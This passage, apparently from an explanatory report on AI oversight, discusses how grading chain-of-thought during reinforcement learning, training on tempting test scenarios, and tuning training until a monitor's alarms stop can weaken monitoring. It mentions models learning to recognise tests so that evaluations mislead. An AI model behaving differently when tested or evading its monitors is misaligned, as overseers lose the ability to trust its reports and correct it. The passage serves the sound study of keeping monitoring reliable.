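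Developers have found it difficult to keep to this policy. OpenAI's 2026 report *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls direct grading of the chain of thought one of the clearest risks to monitoring, and examines training in which this happened by mistake. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, says the graders were language models whose scores fed into the reward. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether the mistake had damaged monitoring. It has also criticised Anthropic for making this kind of mistake more than once, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood warns that training on test situations designed to tempt a model could similarly teach the model to recognise tests,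 which would make later evaluations misleading.

Stated practice in 2026 includes training on some safety signals. OpenAI says it is improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. It also built new evaluations from the incidents with its long-running model, and found that improving the model's scores on these led to safer behaviour in use. Training on known failures makes sense, but it makes tests for those failures weaker evidence about unknown ones.

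Even a monitor that never contributes to the reward loses some of its value if developers adjust the training recipe until its alarms stop, as in the earlier example of keeping the run with the fewest alarms. This influences training much less than a reward does, because a choice among ten runs provides at most 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), while a reward shapes thousands of updates. But the effect accumulates over many rounds of adjustment. A team can guard against it by consulting a second monitor, which uses different evidence, only for the final decision.
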